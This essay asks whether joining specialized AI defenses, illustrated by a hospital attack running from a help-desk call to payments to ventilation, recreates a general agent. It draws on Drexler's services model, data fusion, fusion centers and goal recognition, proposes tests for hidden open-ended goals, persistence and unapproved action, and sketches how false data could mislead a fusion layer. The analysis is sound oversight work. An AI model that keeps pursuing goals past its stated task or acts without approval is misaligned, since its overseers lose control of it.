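# Whether joining specialized AI defenses into one system recreates a general agent

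## Why specialized defenses are joined, and what a general agent is

A specialized defense is an AI system that protects one domain, such as a computer network, a payment system or the machinery of a building. Its task is bounded, meaning that it has a stated end, a time limit, a budget and a fixed set of permitted actions. A typical example is a filter that checks each outgoing bank transfer for signs of fraud. Such systems are well suited to testing because their builders can define success in advance. But attackers have no reason to stay inside one domain. An intruder can get in through one, use what they find there to enter another and do the damage in a third, without any of the defenses detecting enough to raise an alarm.

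Organizations can respond by joining the defenses, which can range from pooling their reports to building a single system that works out what the attacker wants and directs every defense accordingly. A system like that begins to look like a general agent, which pursues open-ended goals across many domains, on its own initiative and with authority to act. An open-ended goal, such as "keep the hospital safe," has no stated endpoint and leaves the system to find its own subgoals and means. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns general agents, and specialized systems were attractive partly because they seemed to make such agents unnecessary. So it matters whether, and at what point, joining specialized systems recreates a general agent.

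### The hospital example

A hospital might have separate specialized defenses for staff accounts, payments and building controls. An attacker could clone the voice of someone in the finance office, call the IT help desk and ask for a password reset before the end of the day. If the help desk agrees, the attacker could use the account to enter the payment system and redirect an insurer's payments to a new bank account. If the finance network also carries traffic for the building controls, the attacker could then reach the ventilation system and start changing the air pressure on a ward.

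Each defense records its own part of the attack, and each part looks routine. The account defense has a record of a password reset after the caller passed an identity check, in a hospital where people forget passwords every day. The payment defense has a record of an authorized user changing some bank details. The building defense has a record of a valid login from an unfamiliar machine and a small change to a pressure setting, much as might happen after a contractor's visit. An alarm threshold low enough to catch any one of these events would trigger constantly. The attack is recognizable because the same account was used for all of it in one afternoon, but none of the defenses has a record of that. The intruder has passed through two seams. A seam is a gap between two specialized defenses that an attack can pass through because neither is responsible for it.

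The first half of the story closely matches documented attacks. HC3's *Social Engineering Attacks Targeting IT Help Desks in the Health Sector* (2024), an alert from the US health department's cybersecurity center, describes callers who used a local area code and posed as finance employees. They gave the last four digits of the employee's social security number and a corporate ID, said their phone was broken, and persuaded the help desk to enroll a new device for multi-factor authentication, the second check after a password. They then targeted logins for insurers' payment websites, filed forms to change bank details, and told payment processors to send legitimate payments to accounts they controlled. A joint advisory by FBI and HHS (2024) reported that attackers moved from email accounts to payment logins in the same way, and that password resets were one way they gained access. Neither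 document reports that the callers cloned a voice, but HC3 warns that attackers may do so and cites a survey of 7,000 people in which one in four had experienced a voice-cloning scam or knew someone who had.

The evidence on ventilation comes mostly from vendors and the trade press. Nozomi Networks' *When Ransomware Turns Off the HVAC*, a security company's account of an attack on a hospital in Winnipeg, explains why air handling is a clinical matter. Standards prescribe pressure, filtration and air changes for each room, and isolation rooms stay at negative pressure so that a contagious patient's air does not drift into the corridor. Paubox, which sells email security to healthcare providers, says that emergency plans generally cover a loss of power or of the electronic health record, but that fewer organizations have rehearsed a long loss of central control over doors and ventilation. According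 to Hospital + Healthcare's *Diagnosing weaknesses in healthcare BMS*, building management systems often share networks with business-critical IT and often escape the attention of security teams. That article describes intruders who enter through the building systems and move into the IT, while the attack in the example moves from the IT into the building systems. None of these sources describes an attack that begins with a phone call and reaches the air supply, so the example combines two kinds of real attack.

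Stricter help desk checks might have stopped this attack at the first step without any AI. HC3 recommends calling the employee back on the number on file or contacting their supervisor, and notes that some hospitals make staff appear in person, though it also warns that the caller may claim to be too busy to take the callback. A skeptic could therefore argue that the hospital needs a better help desk more than it needs joined defenses. That is a good argument for this attack, but the case for joining the defenses rests on intruders who get in some other way, because they would still find the same gaps between the defenses.

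### Drexler's model of many services

K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that many bounded systems can do the work of one general system. His report *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) started from the services AI developers were then producing, such as translation, image recognition and search. Writers on advanced AI had usually imagined it as a single rational agent with goals of its own. In an earlier talk of the same title, Drexler (2018) described a service as doing something that someone wants "in bounded time with bounded resources".

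In the model called comprehensive AI services, a collection of specialized systems becomes general in steps. Research and development consists of tasks such as suggesting designs, testing them, and monitoring and upgrading deployed systems. AI can automate these tasks one at a time. Once it has automated enough of them, developing new services becomes a service too, so when no existing system covers a task, the collection can develop one that does. The collection can then take on almost any task, even though no single system in it can do so or has a goal beyond its own job.

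Drexler's favorite example is translation. A superb translation system would draw on history, chemistry and a deep knowledge of human motives, but it would still be a function that takes in one string of text and returns another. Drexler's account also includes agents, such as a self-driving car, which plans and acts toward a goal but is a product with a bounded task.

On this view, the hospital's defenses don't need a general agent to direct them, because joining them is one more service. Drexler writes that complex services can come from combinations of narrower ones, some of which supply "the service of aggregating and coordinating other service providers". He also argues that a system of services is not equivalent to a utility maximizer, meaning an agent that ranks possible futures and acts to bring about the best one. But his report lists the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like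 behavior as a topic for further study, so his argument shows that a collection of services need not amount to an agent, not that any given collection will never become one.

The way developers build agents has also changed since 2019. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes a newer class of agents, built by adding memory, reasoning and tools to one general-purpose model. A hospital that wants a coordinator today would probably start from such a model, which can already do a much wider range of tasks than the job requires. Developers can still use Drexler's architecture, but they now have to choose it deliberately.

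Section 32 of Drexler's report applies the model to defense on the largest possible scale. The question there is whether the world could stay safe with superintelligent agents in it whose goals conflict with ours. Drexler thinks it could, provided that civilization first uses superintelligent-level services to build its security. The proposal has four elements:

- Red-team/blue-team design competition. AI systems devise attacks and protections against one another in simulation. The simulations favor the attackers in quality, while the proposed security services get an enormous advantage in resources.
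- Anticipatory deployment. The resulting protections go into place before anyone needs them, with more than adequate equipment and computing power.
- Surveillance, which runs continuously and aims to put a reliable upper limit on what any untrusted actor could physically do.
- Physical security measures that forestall the threats. Crude ones would need harsh interventions or tight limits on actors' resources; Drexler expects that good design would permit milder ones.

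At the hospital, the elements would be a practice attack on the help desk, a callback rule and a hold on changed bank details, continuous monitoring, and the means to lock an account or isolate a ventilation controller. Some parts of the proposal suit the hospital less well. Limiting physical capability does little against an intruder who works by telephone. Drexler also mentions operating systems with mathematically proven security guarantees, but such a system would still have carried out this intruder's commands, because the help desk had supplied valid credentials.

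The larger gap is that Drexler says little in Section 32 about who coordinates the services during an attack. The design competition and the deployment happen beforehand. Surveillance and protective measures continue throughout, and something has to establish that a reset, a bank change and a login are part of the same attack, then decide which of the available measures comes first. Drexler wants the measures to be as acceptable as the situation allows, "conditioned on global effectiveness", but a service confined to one domain cannot judge global effectiveness. He concedes that the section raises more questions than it can explore. Elsewhere he expects people to keep the strategic decisions and AI to take tactical ones where speed counts, but it is still unclear who is in command when an attack crosses domains too fast for a person to decide each action. Richard Ngo's objection to the services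 model, that whatever oversees the services may itself have to be an agent, applies here.

### The shared picture and the unified planner

Two designs could fill the gap. A shared picture combines reports from all domains into one description but doesn't direct any defenses. In the hospital, it would show that one account had reset its password, changed an insurer's bank details and logged in to the ventilation system since lunch. The separate defenses, or the people on duty, would then decide how to respond. A unified planner is a single system that infers the attacker's intent and directs defenses in every domain. It might conclude that the intruder is after the money and is using the ventilation as a distraction. It might then check that the isolation rooms would hold their pressure before freezing the payment, locking the account and cutting the link to the building controls.

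A chain of functions makes it easier to compare a shared picture with a unified planner. Fusing merges the reports. Intent inference estimates the attacker's goal from the actions observed so far. Planning selects responses and orders them, which matters because locking the account alerts the intruder. Acting carries out the plan. Learning changes how the system will respond next time. Directing is the human role of setting goals, priorities and limits before or during an attack. A shared picture only fuses reports, whereas a unified planner performs every function from fusing to acting and usually learns as well.

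A designer can stop automating at any point in the chain. One hospital might have the system combine reports and guess the intruder's aim, but leave the response to staff. Another might let the system draft a plan and wait for a signature. The question for each function is whether it needs an open-ended goal or only a bounded task.

That requires telling the two apart, and *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) supplies useful notation. It defines an intention as a bundle of five items, which are a target or a condition to maintain (*g*), a priority (*p*), a persistence condition that governs how long the intention stays in force (*κ*), a termination condition (*τ*), and the set of permissible behaviors (*B*). "Freeze transfers to the new bank account until the finance director has checked it, or for four hours at most" specifies every item that matters. "Keep the hospital safe" specifies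 the target but leaves *τ* and *B* blank, so the system has to supply its own means and has no stopping point.

Many real duties fall in between. The duty to keep isolation rooms at negative pressure has no natural end, but the controller can do only a few things, such as speed up a fan or close a damper. Operators can turn such a duty into a bounded task by issuing it for one shift at a time. This helps less if the system renews its own orders and carries its plans over from one shift to the next, because the task then has no real time limit.

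### Six marks of a general agent

The word "agent" has no agreed definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026) surveyed the field in *Defining AI Agents* and found that researchers and companies use it for quite different things. OpenAI's definition covers systems that independently accomplish tasks on a user's behalf, which might include a good fraud filter. Anthropic's covers language models that direct their own processes and use of tools, which would exclude the filter. For joined defenses, six marks cover the properties at issue, and each has a test that a hospital could run on a real system, preferably in a rehearsal.

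| Mark | Test |
|---|---|
| Breadth across domains | Give the system a task from a domain outside its design, without retraining, and compare the results with a standard fixed beforehand. |
| An open-ended goal | Look in its instructions for an end, a time limit, a budget and a list of permitted actions. Then bring about the stated end and see whether it stops. |
| Initiative in setting subgoals | Go through the logs and count the subtasks that no person and no written procedure called for. |
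| Persistence over time | Interrupt or restart the system in the middle of a job and see whether it resumes the old plan unprompted. |
| Authority to act | Have staff withhold every approval for an hour and record which actions still take effect. |
| Adaptation of its own methods | Block a method that used to work and see whether the system finds another without an update from its developers. |

Breadth is hard to measure. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade generality on a scale from mastery of a single task, with no transfer even to closely related tasks, up to the full range of human cognitive work. As Lassiter and Bent complain, the scale doesn't define mastery, so the standard for it has to be fixed beforehand. Joined systems are harder to grade because the whole can cover domains that no part covers. Ngo (2020) argues in *AGI safety from first principles* that the traits of a goal-directed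 agent need not be in a single neural network and can belong to a group, so the tests have to cover the joined system as well as each component.

The test for an open-ended goal has two parts because the goal a system pursues may differ from its instructions. Ngo distinguishes between the objective that designers built or selected a system to meet and any goal that the system itself has come to pursue. A payment defense may have clearly bounded instructions and still, after training, keep looking for fraud once a case is closed. Reading the instructions would not reveal this, but watching what the system does after its stated endpoint might.

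*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes scoring systems from 0 to 4 on five dimensions of behavior: purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence. The volition and temporal commitment scales can be used to measure initiative and persistence. On volition, a system that does nothing without a prompt scores 0, and one that launches multi-step plans independently scores 3. On temporal commitment, a system that holds a plan for two or three steps scores 1, and one that holds it against deliberate disruption scores 4. The scheme still needs validation, as Chiappetta and Mahari acknowledge. It also has no dimension for authority, so a system with no permissions could get full marks.

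Lassiter and Bent reproduce a separate OECD scale for authority. At the lowest level the system only recommends. At the next it acts if a person approves, then it acts unless a person intervenes, and at the highest it acts with no human involvement. What the system can act on also matters. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate a system that can take a few minor actions in the physical world as highly as one with moderate power that works only through people, which seems right for a ventilation controller. They rate observation-only systems at zero, but give ChatGPT-3.5, which could take no action in the world, a 2 out of 5 because its answers influence what people decide. For the same reason, a shared picture deserves more than a zero if the duty staff follow it every time, even though it seems to only observe. The test in the table would miss that influence, so a hospital should also count how often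 the staff depart from what the picture suggests.

Drexler's services model separates development from application. A separate process gathers experience, builds a better version and tests it before release, while the version in use stays unchanged. By this distinction, a defense that rewrites its own detection rules during an attack would score high on adaptation, while one that its developers retrain every night would score low, however quickly it improves.

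All six marks come in degrees, and a system can have some without the others. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's five-point scales, a Waymo self-driving car gets 4 for autonomy, 4 for its effect on the world and 4 for the complexity of its goals, but only 2 for generality. ChatGPT-3.5 gets 3 for generality and 2 for autonomy. Averaging hides such differences. Chiappetta and Mahari take the mean of their five scores, so a system with 4 on everything except volition, where it has 0, averages 3.2 and falls in their second-highest band even though it never starts anything by itself. A profile that keeps the scores separate shows this lack of initiative, which could be the most important fact about the system for the hospital.

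The marks can also be controlled separately. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) traces an agent's autonomy to how people configure it, and the complexity of the goals it can pursue to its memory and underlying model. Neither depends on its tools. A hospital could therefore revoke the ventilation credentials without affecting the analysis, or wipe the memory between shifts while keeping the credentials in place. Chiappetta and Mahari go further and treat the whole profile as a design decision.

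That may be too confident. Ngo agrees that agency does not simply emerge from intelligence and that training has to select for it. But he expects competition among many agents to select for it strongly, because agents do better if they plan further ahead and adapt to hostile moves. Training a defense against inventive attackers is this kind of competition. Builders trying to improve detection might also get some initiative and persistence, which is a reason to run the tests on the finished system rather than judge it by its design.

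A shared picture needs breadth, and some persistence to connect a phone call at noon with a login at four. It doesn't need the other marks of a general agent, although its influence on staff leaves some doubt about this. A unified planner has breadth and authority by definition. It may also need an open-ended goal, initiative and the freedom to change its own methods, depending on what each function in the chain requires. Merging reports requires the least.

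## Combining reports into a shared picture

The standard account of how to merge reports comes from the US military. In the late 1980s, a panel of the Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL), a Defense Department committee on research, devised a model of data fusion because engineers were using the term to mean different things. Steinberg, Bowman and colleagues (2023), who helped develop the model, now define data fusion as "the process of combining data to estimate entity states". An entity can be almost anything, including a radio signal, a user account or an entire situation, and its state is whatever someone wants to know about it. The definition doesn't require the system to do anything with the estimate.

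### The levels of the JDL model

The model divides fusion into numbered levels according to what the system estimates. Level 0 deals with signals, which at the hospital would include the sound on the help desk's phone line, the traffic reaching the ventilation controller and the readings from a pressure sensor. Processing at this level filters out noise and corrects for calibration, so that the system doesn't mistake sensor drift for a change in air pressure.

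Level 1 deals with individual objects, such as an account, a laptop or a fan. Much of the difficulty is working out which observations belong to the same object. The help desk's ticket might have an employee's name, the payment system a user number and the ventilation log only a network address. If the system fails to match them, it will probably miss the attack whatever it does afterward. Even a small error can prevent a match. According to a White House review (2010), a misspelled name led the State Department to believe at first that Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, who tried to blow up an airliner bound for Detroit on Christmas Day 2009, had no valid US visa.

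Level 2 covers relationships, such as how the password reset, the changed bank details and the ventilation login are linked. Level 3 is also descriptive, however alarming its forecasts. It estimates impact, such as how much money will go to the new bank account at the next payment run, or how long an isolation room would stay at negative pressure if the fans slowed down. It also covers what the intruder may do next, which depends on the intruder's goal, so predicting it requires more than merging reports.

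Level 4 is where the model begins to include commands as well as estimates. It was originally called "process refinement" and combined monitoring the system's own performance with adjusting how it collects data. Recognizing that a pressure sensor has gone silent is an estimate, whereas making a controller report every second instead of every minute is a command. When the designers revised the model in the late 1990s, they kept the assessment of the system as a form of fusion and moved the commands to a parallel set of functions called resource management. *Revisiting the JDL Data Fusion Model II*, a 2004 paper by Llinas, Bowman and colleagues, includes a table in which Levels 0 to 3 each end in an estimate, while the entries for Level 4 are planning, control and action.

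The more recent *Data fusion information group (DFIG) model meets AI+ML* (Blasch, Sullivan and colleagues, 2022) makes the same division, using machine learning for awareness at Levels 1 to 3 and reinforcement learning for control at Level 4. But putting both on a single numbered list still causes confusion. *Reclassifying Fusion*, Passmore's survey of 1,647 fusion methods, counts at least ten naming schemes in use at once and lists the mixing of estimation with control among the causes of confusion. A hospital buying a "Level 4" product would need to ask whether it only reports on its sensors or also controls them.

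Readers can also mistake the numbered levels for a sequence of steps. The designers meant data to move freely between levels, so a suspicion at Level 2 that one intruder caused several events could prompt a second look at the phone recording at Level 0.

### How much three alerts prove

Merging weak alerts can produce strong evidence. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a coordinated attack on the hospital on any given day is 1 in 10,000. Each of the three defenses raises an alert with probability 0.5 on a day with an attack and 0.01 on a day without one, so an alert is 50 times as likely on a day with an attack. By Bayes' rule, each alert multiplies the odds of an attack by 50, as long as the alerts are independent, meaning that once we know whether there is an attack, seeing one alert doesn't change the probability of another.

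The odds start at 1 to 9,999. One alert raises them to 50 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.5%, which is too low to justify waking anyone up. Two alerts raise the probability to 20%. Three raise the odds to 125,000 to 9,999, a probability of about 93%.

In 10 million days there would be 1,000 attacks, and all three alerts would appear in 125 of them. On days without an attack, all three would appear by coincidence about 10 times. So of the roughly 135 days with all three alerts, 125 would involve a real attack.

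Now suppose that all three defenses receive updates from the same supplier, and that on 1 day in 2,000 a faulty update sets off all three alerts. Over the 10 million days, that adds about 5,000 false alarms. Real attacks now account for 125 of the roughly 5,135 days with all three alerts, so the probability of an attack given three alerts falls to about 2.4%. A fourth alert from another system with the same update would lower the probability further, to about 1.2%, because the faulty update always sets off the fourth alert and an attack does so only half the time.

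The system needs to know about the update to give a useful answer again. If the update log rules out a fault, the probability returns to 93%. If the log confirms one, the alerts are worthless as evidence and the probability drops back to 1 in 10,000. Fusion therefore requires knowledge of causes that domains share, such as common software, a power dip, a clock change or the day when forty new nurses start work. A specialized defense has little reason to hold this knowledge. The account defense, for example, doesn't need to know that the payment defense runs the same software.

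Software that learns from past records has a similar problem. Salerno, Hinman and colleagues (2003) point out in *Information Fusion for Situational Awareness* that most learning methods assume independent samples, but records of related people and events aren't independent. They also warn that when real cases are rare, the resulting models can produce many false alarms and misses. A hospital may never have suffered a coordinated attack, so it would have to estimate a figure like the 0.5 above from rehearsals or other hospitals' experience.

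### Why the search needs a hypothesis

The calculation starts with three alerts that someone has already put side by side, but finding those alerts is harder. If each of three domains logs 200 events a day, there are 8 million possible combinations of one event from each. A fourth domain raises the total to 1.6 billion. Even if only one combination in a million looks suspicious by chance, adding the fourth domain would raise the hospital's false leads from 8 a day to 1,600. Passmore observes that fusion becomes a different kind of problem at this point, because estimating the state of one object is fairly compact, while working out which objects are related, and how, is combinatorial.

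Salerno and colleagues concluded that the search space had to shrink drastically before such analysis could work in some fields. Faster computers help, but they don't reduce the number of coincidences that look like attacks. To narrow the search, the system needs some idea of what an attack would look like. For example, if it assumes that an intruder with a stolen finance login will try to redirect a payment, it can limit the search to password resets followed by changes to bank details. Even grouping events by account assumes that the intruder will keep using the same account, so it would miss an intruder who switches accounts between steps.

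People can write such hypotheses in advance as templates of known attacks, but an attacker may do something new. To deal with this, Llinas and colleagues proposed an additional process in which analysts look through old data for unexplained patterns and guess at what might lie behind them. The analysts then generalize the guess into a model and test it on further cases before adding it to the system that checks live data. In 2004 analysts did most of this by hand. *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment* (Steinberg, 2006) describes a more flexible method in which the system itself generates candidate explanations, evaluates them and refines them as data arrive. Such a system does more on its own than one that relies on templates, though its task can still be limited to explaining the events in the incoming data.

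A hypothesis can also lead analysts to miss an attack. Before the Christmas Day plot, US analysts were concentrating on what al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen might do to American interests in Yemen. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) lists this focus among fourteen points of failure, because the group was also preparing an attack on the United States. Similarly, a hospital that searches only for payment fraud might dismiss the ventilation login as noise. Reserving some of the search for combinations that fit no current hypothesis would partly address this problem, but it would produce more false leads.

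### Choosing where to look next

A shared picture is more useful if the system can request missing information. After the three alerts, when the probability of an attack is 2.4%, the best thing to check is whether a faulty update went out that day. About 97 times in 100, the log will show that it did, and the staff can relax. If it doesn't, the probability of an attack rises to 93%. Steinberg describes systems that choose what to check this way, by anticipating which data would resolve an ambiguity and managing sensors "to maximize the value of returned data".

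Reading a log hardly counts as an action, but other ways of gathering information have effects. Phoning the employee whose account is in use interrupts them, and could warn the intruder if the intruder has taken over the number. Frequent requests can slow down an old ventilation controller. Searching an employee's mailbox invades their privacy even if it turns up nothing. A camera that turns toward the finance office stops covering the loading dock, and an attacker who understands the system could use a decoy to draw the camera away. A system that chooses where to look next is therefore taking a small action and has a small amount of authority.

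The system doesn't need an open-ended goal, however. Llinas and colleagues noticed that if each level can keep requesting more from the others, the exchange could go on forever, so they called for a "stopping criterion". At the hospital, the system might stop when the probability of an attack rises above 90% or falls below 1 in 1,000, or after twenty queries or ten minutes. Its operators could also list the queries it may make without approval. These rules limit how long the search lasts and which actions are permitted, unlike an instruction to find out everything relevant to the hospital's security.

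Fusion engineers have described the combination of estimating and managing in terms of agency. Steinberg and colleagues discuss an architecture in which each fusion component is paired with one that manages resources, and each pair acts as a "quasi-autonomous agent" that gathers data to meet its "evolving objectives". If those objectives can only change from one listed question to the next, the system's task is still bounded, but a system that can decide for itself what is worth knowing has started to set its own subgoals.

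### Two US fusion centers

Congress has twice set up a center to combine reports from many agencies while leaving the response to others. The National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) was created in 2004 because agencies had failed to piece together warnings before the attacks of September 11, 2001. Under the U.S. Code's *National Counterterrorism Center* section, its director "may not direct the execution of counterterrorism operations". But the center does more than combine reports, because the same section makes it responsible for strategic planning, lets it assign roles to other agencies and requires it to monitor how they carry out the plans.

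The National Counterterrorism Center acquired these functions in stages. By its own account, it absorbed an earlier body that handled information sharing, watchlists and situational awareness. It took on strategic planning in the 2004 reorganization and expanded again in 2005 for "mission management." This history suggests a pressure to give planning to whoever has the fullest picture, which a hospital might also feel.

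The Christmas Day plot tested the center's ability to combine reports. On November 18, Abdulmutallab's father had told the US embassy in Abuja that his son might be under the influence of extremists and planned to travel to Yemen. Other agencies had partial information about the Yemeni group's plans and about a man who turned out to be Abdulmutallab. The White House review found that analysts at both NCTC and the CIA had access to all of this information but never connected it. It also found that no single part of the counterterrorism community took responsibility for pursuing the threat to the end.

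The Senate committee was harsher about the center, judging it inadequately organized for its missions. The committee also cast some doubt on the White House's conclusion that poor information sharing was not to blame. It found that a misconfigured computer profile had kept an FBI analyst from seeing relevant reports, and that the CIA had distributed key reporting only after the attack. Several other findings were that agencies had failed to look further. For instance, NCTC's watchlisting office did no additional research on Abdulmutallab, and the National Security Agency passed up possible chances to collect more information.

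Both inquiries had the benefit of hindsight, as the committee acknowledged, and the relevant reports were among thousands of others. Failures of this kind also become public more often than successes do. Still, the case shows that pooling information doesn't by itself close the gaps between agencies. The agencies had shared much of the information, but none thought that tracking every terrorist threat was its job.

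By contrast, the National Biosurveillance Integration Center (NBIC), which Congress created in 2007, received too little information. Its task is to spot outbreaks and biological attacks early by combining data on human health, animals, plants, food and the environment. For *Biosurveillance* (2015), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, surveyed the center's 19 partner agencies. Only 5 shared their data with the center, and only 3 had sent it a dedicated liaison. Of the 11 partners with key roles in biosurveillance, 8 said the center's products helped them identify biological events little or not at all, mostly because they could get the same information faster from one another. GAO's options for the center included repealing the law that created it.

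Distrust may have been part of the cause. In testimony, GAO (2016) repeated its 2009 finding that some partners didn't trust the center to use their information properly and that others doubted working with it was worthwhile. These two problems can reinforce each other, because when partners withhold data, the center has less to offer them in return.

The center had improved by the time of GAO's *Biodefense* (2023). Officials from 11 of 12 agencies said they used its products, along with other sources, to keep up with events around the world, and several found them particularly helpful early in the COVID-19 pandemic. This is limited evidence of success, because GAO had chosen agencies that were already involved with the center or familiar with its work, and an agency can use a daily summary without detecting outbreaks any earlier. The center still had no clearly defined performance measures,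 and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention still couldn't share the raw data it collects because its agreements with state and local governments don't allow it.

Since then Congress has broken up the Homeland Security office that housed NBIC. In *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, a blog post on chemical security, Coyle (2026) reports that the department has dispersed the office's functions, funding and staff, but doesn't mention NBIC. Coyle expects the changes to weaken the office's work within the department.

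A hospital has some advantages over the federal government. It owns most of its systems, can configure them to share logs, and can make reporting a condition of purchase. But the insurer, the payment processor and the company that maintains the ventilation are separate organizations with their own contracts and legal duties. Like NBIC, the hospital may have to rely on whatever information they are willing to release.

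### Risks of a central layer

Joining the reports gives attackers a new target. An intruder who can feed false data into the shared picture may not need to evade the separate defenses. In the example with the three alerts, a forged notice of a faulty update would lower the estimated probability of an attack from 93% to 1 in 10,000 while the attack was under way. An intruder could also trigger alerts deliberately, hoping that the staff would respond by shutting down the building controls.

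Llinas and colleagues note that most common fusion methods treat all sources as equally reliable, which is often wrong. They suggest discarding poor data, discounting doubtful data before merging them, or changing the merging method to account for reliability. They also discuss how a system should handle a new report that contradicts its current picture. Many methods give priority to the newest information, but in a network of unreliable sources, order of arrival is a poor guide to whether a report is true. An alternative is to keep every report, including the rejected ones, so that the system can restore an earlier conclusion. A forged update notice at four o'clock would then not erase the record of the password reset at noon, and the staff could reopen the case once they found the forgery.

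The layer could also become a single point of failure. If each defense keeps working on its own, losing the layer only returns the hospital to where it started. But if the hospital has raised the defenses' alarm thresholds because the layer was catching subtler cases, an outage would leave every domain less protected than before the layer was added. A backup helps only if it can fail independently. The US government had given NCTC and the CIA overlapping duties so that one might catch what the other missed. But analysts at both were concentrating on Yemen, so the two shared a cause of failure, much like three alerts that depend on the same update.

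Surveillance is harder to prevent by design, because the layer needs identifying details to link events. A record that joins logins, phone calls, payments and door swipes shows where an employee went all day and whom they spoke to. In a hospital, it may also reveal things about patients. The law that created NBIC requires its systems to use the minimum necessary patient data, and the center's partnership with the Department of Veterans Affairs relies on aggregated records with identities removed. Such records are enough to spot an outbreak, but a count of the day's password resets won't show that one account was behind the whole attack. The hospital could replace names with consistent codes and let staff look up a name only when a case reaches a set threshold. This would preserve most of the links, although whoever controlled the lookup could still identify everyone.

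The purpose of combining reports can also widen. NCTC's main analytical mission excludes intelligence that concerns only domestic terrorism, but the statute allows the center to receive, keep and pass on such intelligence, subject to other laws and guidelines. A hospital that built its layer to catch intruders might be tempted to use it to check when nurses take their breaks.

### Which marks a shared picture has

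A shared picture has two of the six marks of a general agent. It has breadth, at least for describing events, and persistence, since its memory lasts longer than the attacks it is meant to detect. Neither requires an open-ended goal, because operators can assign the work of updating the picture one shift at a time, with a fixed list of queries. The system also does not have to adapt its own methods during an attack, because its developers can add new patterns after testing them.

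Initiative and authority depend on Level 4. A system that only merges what it receives has neither, apart from its influence on the people who read its output. A system that chooses its own queries has a little of both, and has more when it can inspect more and choose its queries more freely. A hospital could limit both by approving a list of queries in advance, but it would still need a hypothesis about the attacker to decide which queries to include.

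## Inferring what the attacker intends

A hypothesis about an intruder is most useful if it includes the intruder's goal, which shapes what they will do next. Suppose an intruder has taken over a finance account at the hospital and is exploring the ventilation controls. They could be a thief looking around the network or a saboteur who means to harm patients. Freezing payments would stop the thief but not the saboteur, and the staff can't freeze everything without closing the hospital.

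### Capability, opportunity and intent

Steinberg treats a threat as the product of an attacker's capability, opportunity and intent, an analysis he credits to two other fusion researchers, Little and Rogova. Because it is a product, there is no threat if any of the three is missing. An intruder with no route to the ventilation can't endanger the wards that way, however much they want to.

Capability covers technology, materials, skills and a means of delivering the attack. Opportunity covers access to the target and its weaknesses, along with the attacker's estimate of the consequences, including retaliation. Intent has three layers, from top to bottom: an objective such as wealth or revenge, a means such as trickery or coercion, and a particular target and effect.

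The hospital knows most about opportunity, because it can inspect its own networks. It learns about capability from what the intruder has managed so far. Intent is harder to establish because nobody can observe it directly. Steinberg points out that models of human behavior are much weaker than the physical models engineers use to track moving objects.

The hospital can sometimes avoid having to infer intent. If it separates the finance network from the building controls, it removes the opportunity to move between them, whatever the intruder wants. But it can't separate every system that has to exchange data, and once an intruder is inside, most emergency measures disrupt something. An estimate of intent helps the staff choose which disruption to accept.

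### Planning in reverse

Computer scientists call the task of working out someone's goal from their actions goal recognition or plan recognition. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, compare it to "planning in reverse", because the recognizer starts with some of the actions and looks for the goal, instead of starting with a goal and looking for actions that achieve it.

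Most earlier systems compared the observed actions with a library of known plans. Ramírez and Geffner's method needs only a description of the possible actions and a list of goals the person might have. For each goal, ordinary planning software finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions and the cheapest plan that doesn't. The difference is the extra cost of pursuing that goal in the observed way, and it is negative if the observed actions are a shortcut. The method then turns the cost into odds:

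odds of the observed actions, given the goal = exp(−β × extra cost)

Here exp is the exponential function, and β is a positive number that measures how strongly the person favors efficient plans. If β is large, they almost never waste a step. If it is close to zero, their actions reveal very little about their goal.

Suppose the hospital initially gives fraud a probability of 0.9 and sabotage 0.1, and sets β to 1. The intruder skips the payment system and maps the ventilation controls. This adds 3 steps to a thief's path but removes 3 from a saboteur's.

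| | Fraud | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Extra cost in steps | 3 | −3 |
| Odds of the observed actions | 0.050 | 20.1 |
| Probability of the observed actions | 0.047 | 0.953 |
| Prior × probability | 0.043 | 0.095 |
| Updated probability of the goal | 31% | 69% |

The fourth row converts the odds into a probability by dividing the odds by one plus the odds. Skipping that step would put the chance of sabotage at 98% instead of 69%.

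The answer depends heavily on the assumed value of β and the list of goals. With β at 0.1, the same actions raise the chance of sabotage only from 10% to 13%, and a hospital has few past intrusions from which to estimate β. As for the goals, suppose the intruder might also want to hold the ventilation for ransom, and the hospital gives fraud a prior probability of 0.8 and the other two goals 0.1 each. If mapping the controls also saves an extortionist 3 steps, sabotage and extortion each have a probability of about 42%. A hospital that had left extortion off the list would miss a likely explanation.

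Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on six kinds of problem, including one in which a simulated hacker might break into, vandalize or steal data from a set of servers. There were 15 possible goals on average, and the hacker's best plans took roughly 20 steps. When the recognizer was given only 10% of the actions, the true goal was always among those it ranked most likely, with an average of 1.8 goals tied for first. When it was given half of the actions, it always ranked the true goal alone in first. This took between 26 seconds and about three minutes with the exact planner, and 4 to 6 seconds with an approximate one.

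That test was easy because the simulated hackers followed the most efficient plan and weren't trying to hide anything. The method also assumes that actions have predictable effects and that the observer knows the exact starting situation. It is also limited to the most efficient plans. If there were four equally efficient ways to sabotage the ventilation and only one involved mapping the controls, the method would give a 50% chance that a saboteur would map them, when the chance should be 25%.

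### The case for a bounded task

Goal recognition is a bounded task. The recognizer receives a list of goals and a record of actions, runs its planner twice for each goal, returns a set of probabilities and stops. Its operators can limit the running time, and it doesn't need the ability to change anything.

The recognizer contains a planner that works out the best way to sabotage a hospital, but only to measure a cost, much as a chess player works out an opponent's best move without wanting the opponent to win. The practical concern is that the sabotage plan would be useful to a real attacker, so the hospital should delete it after each calculation.

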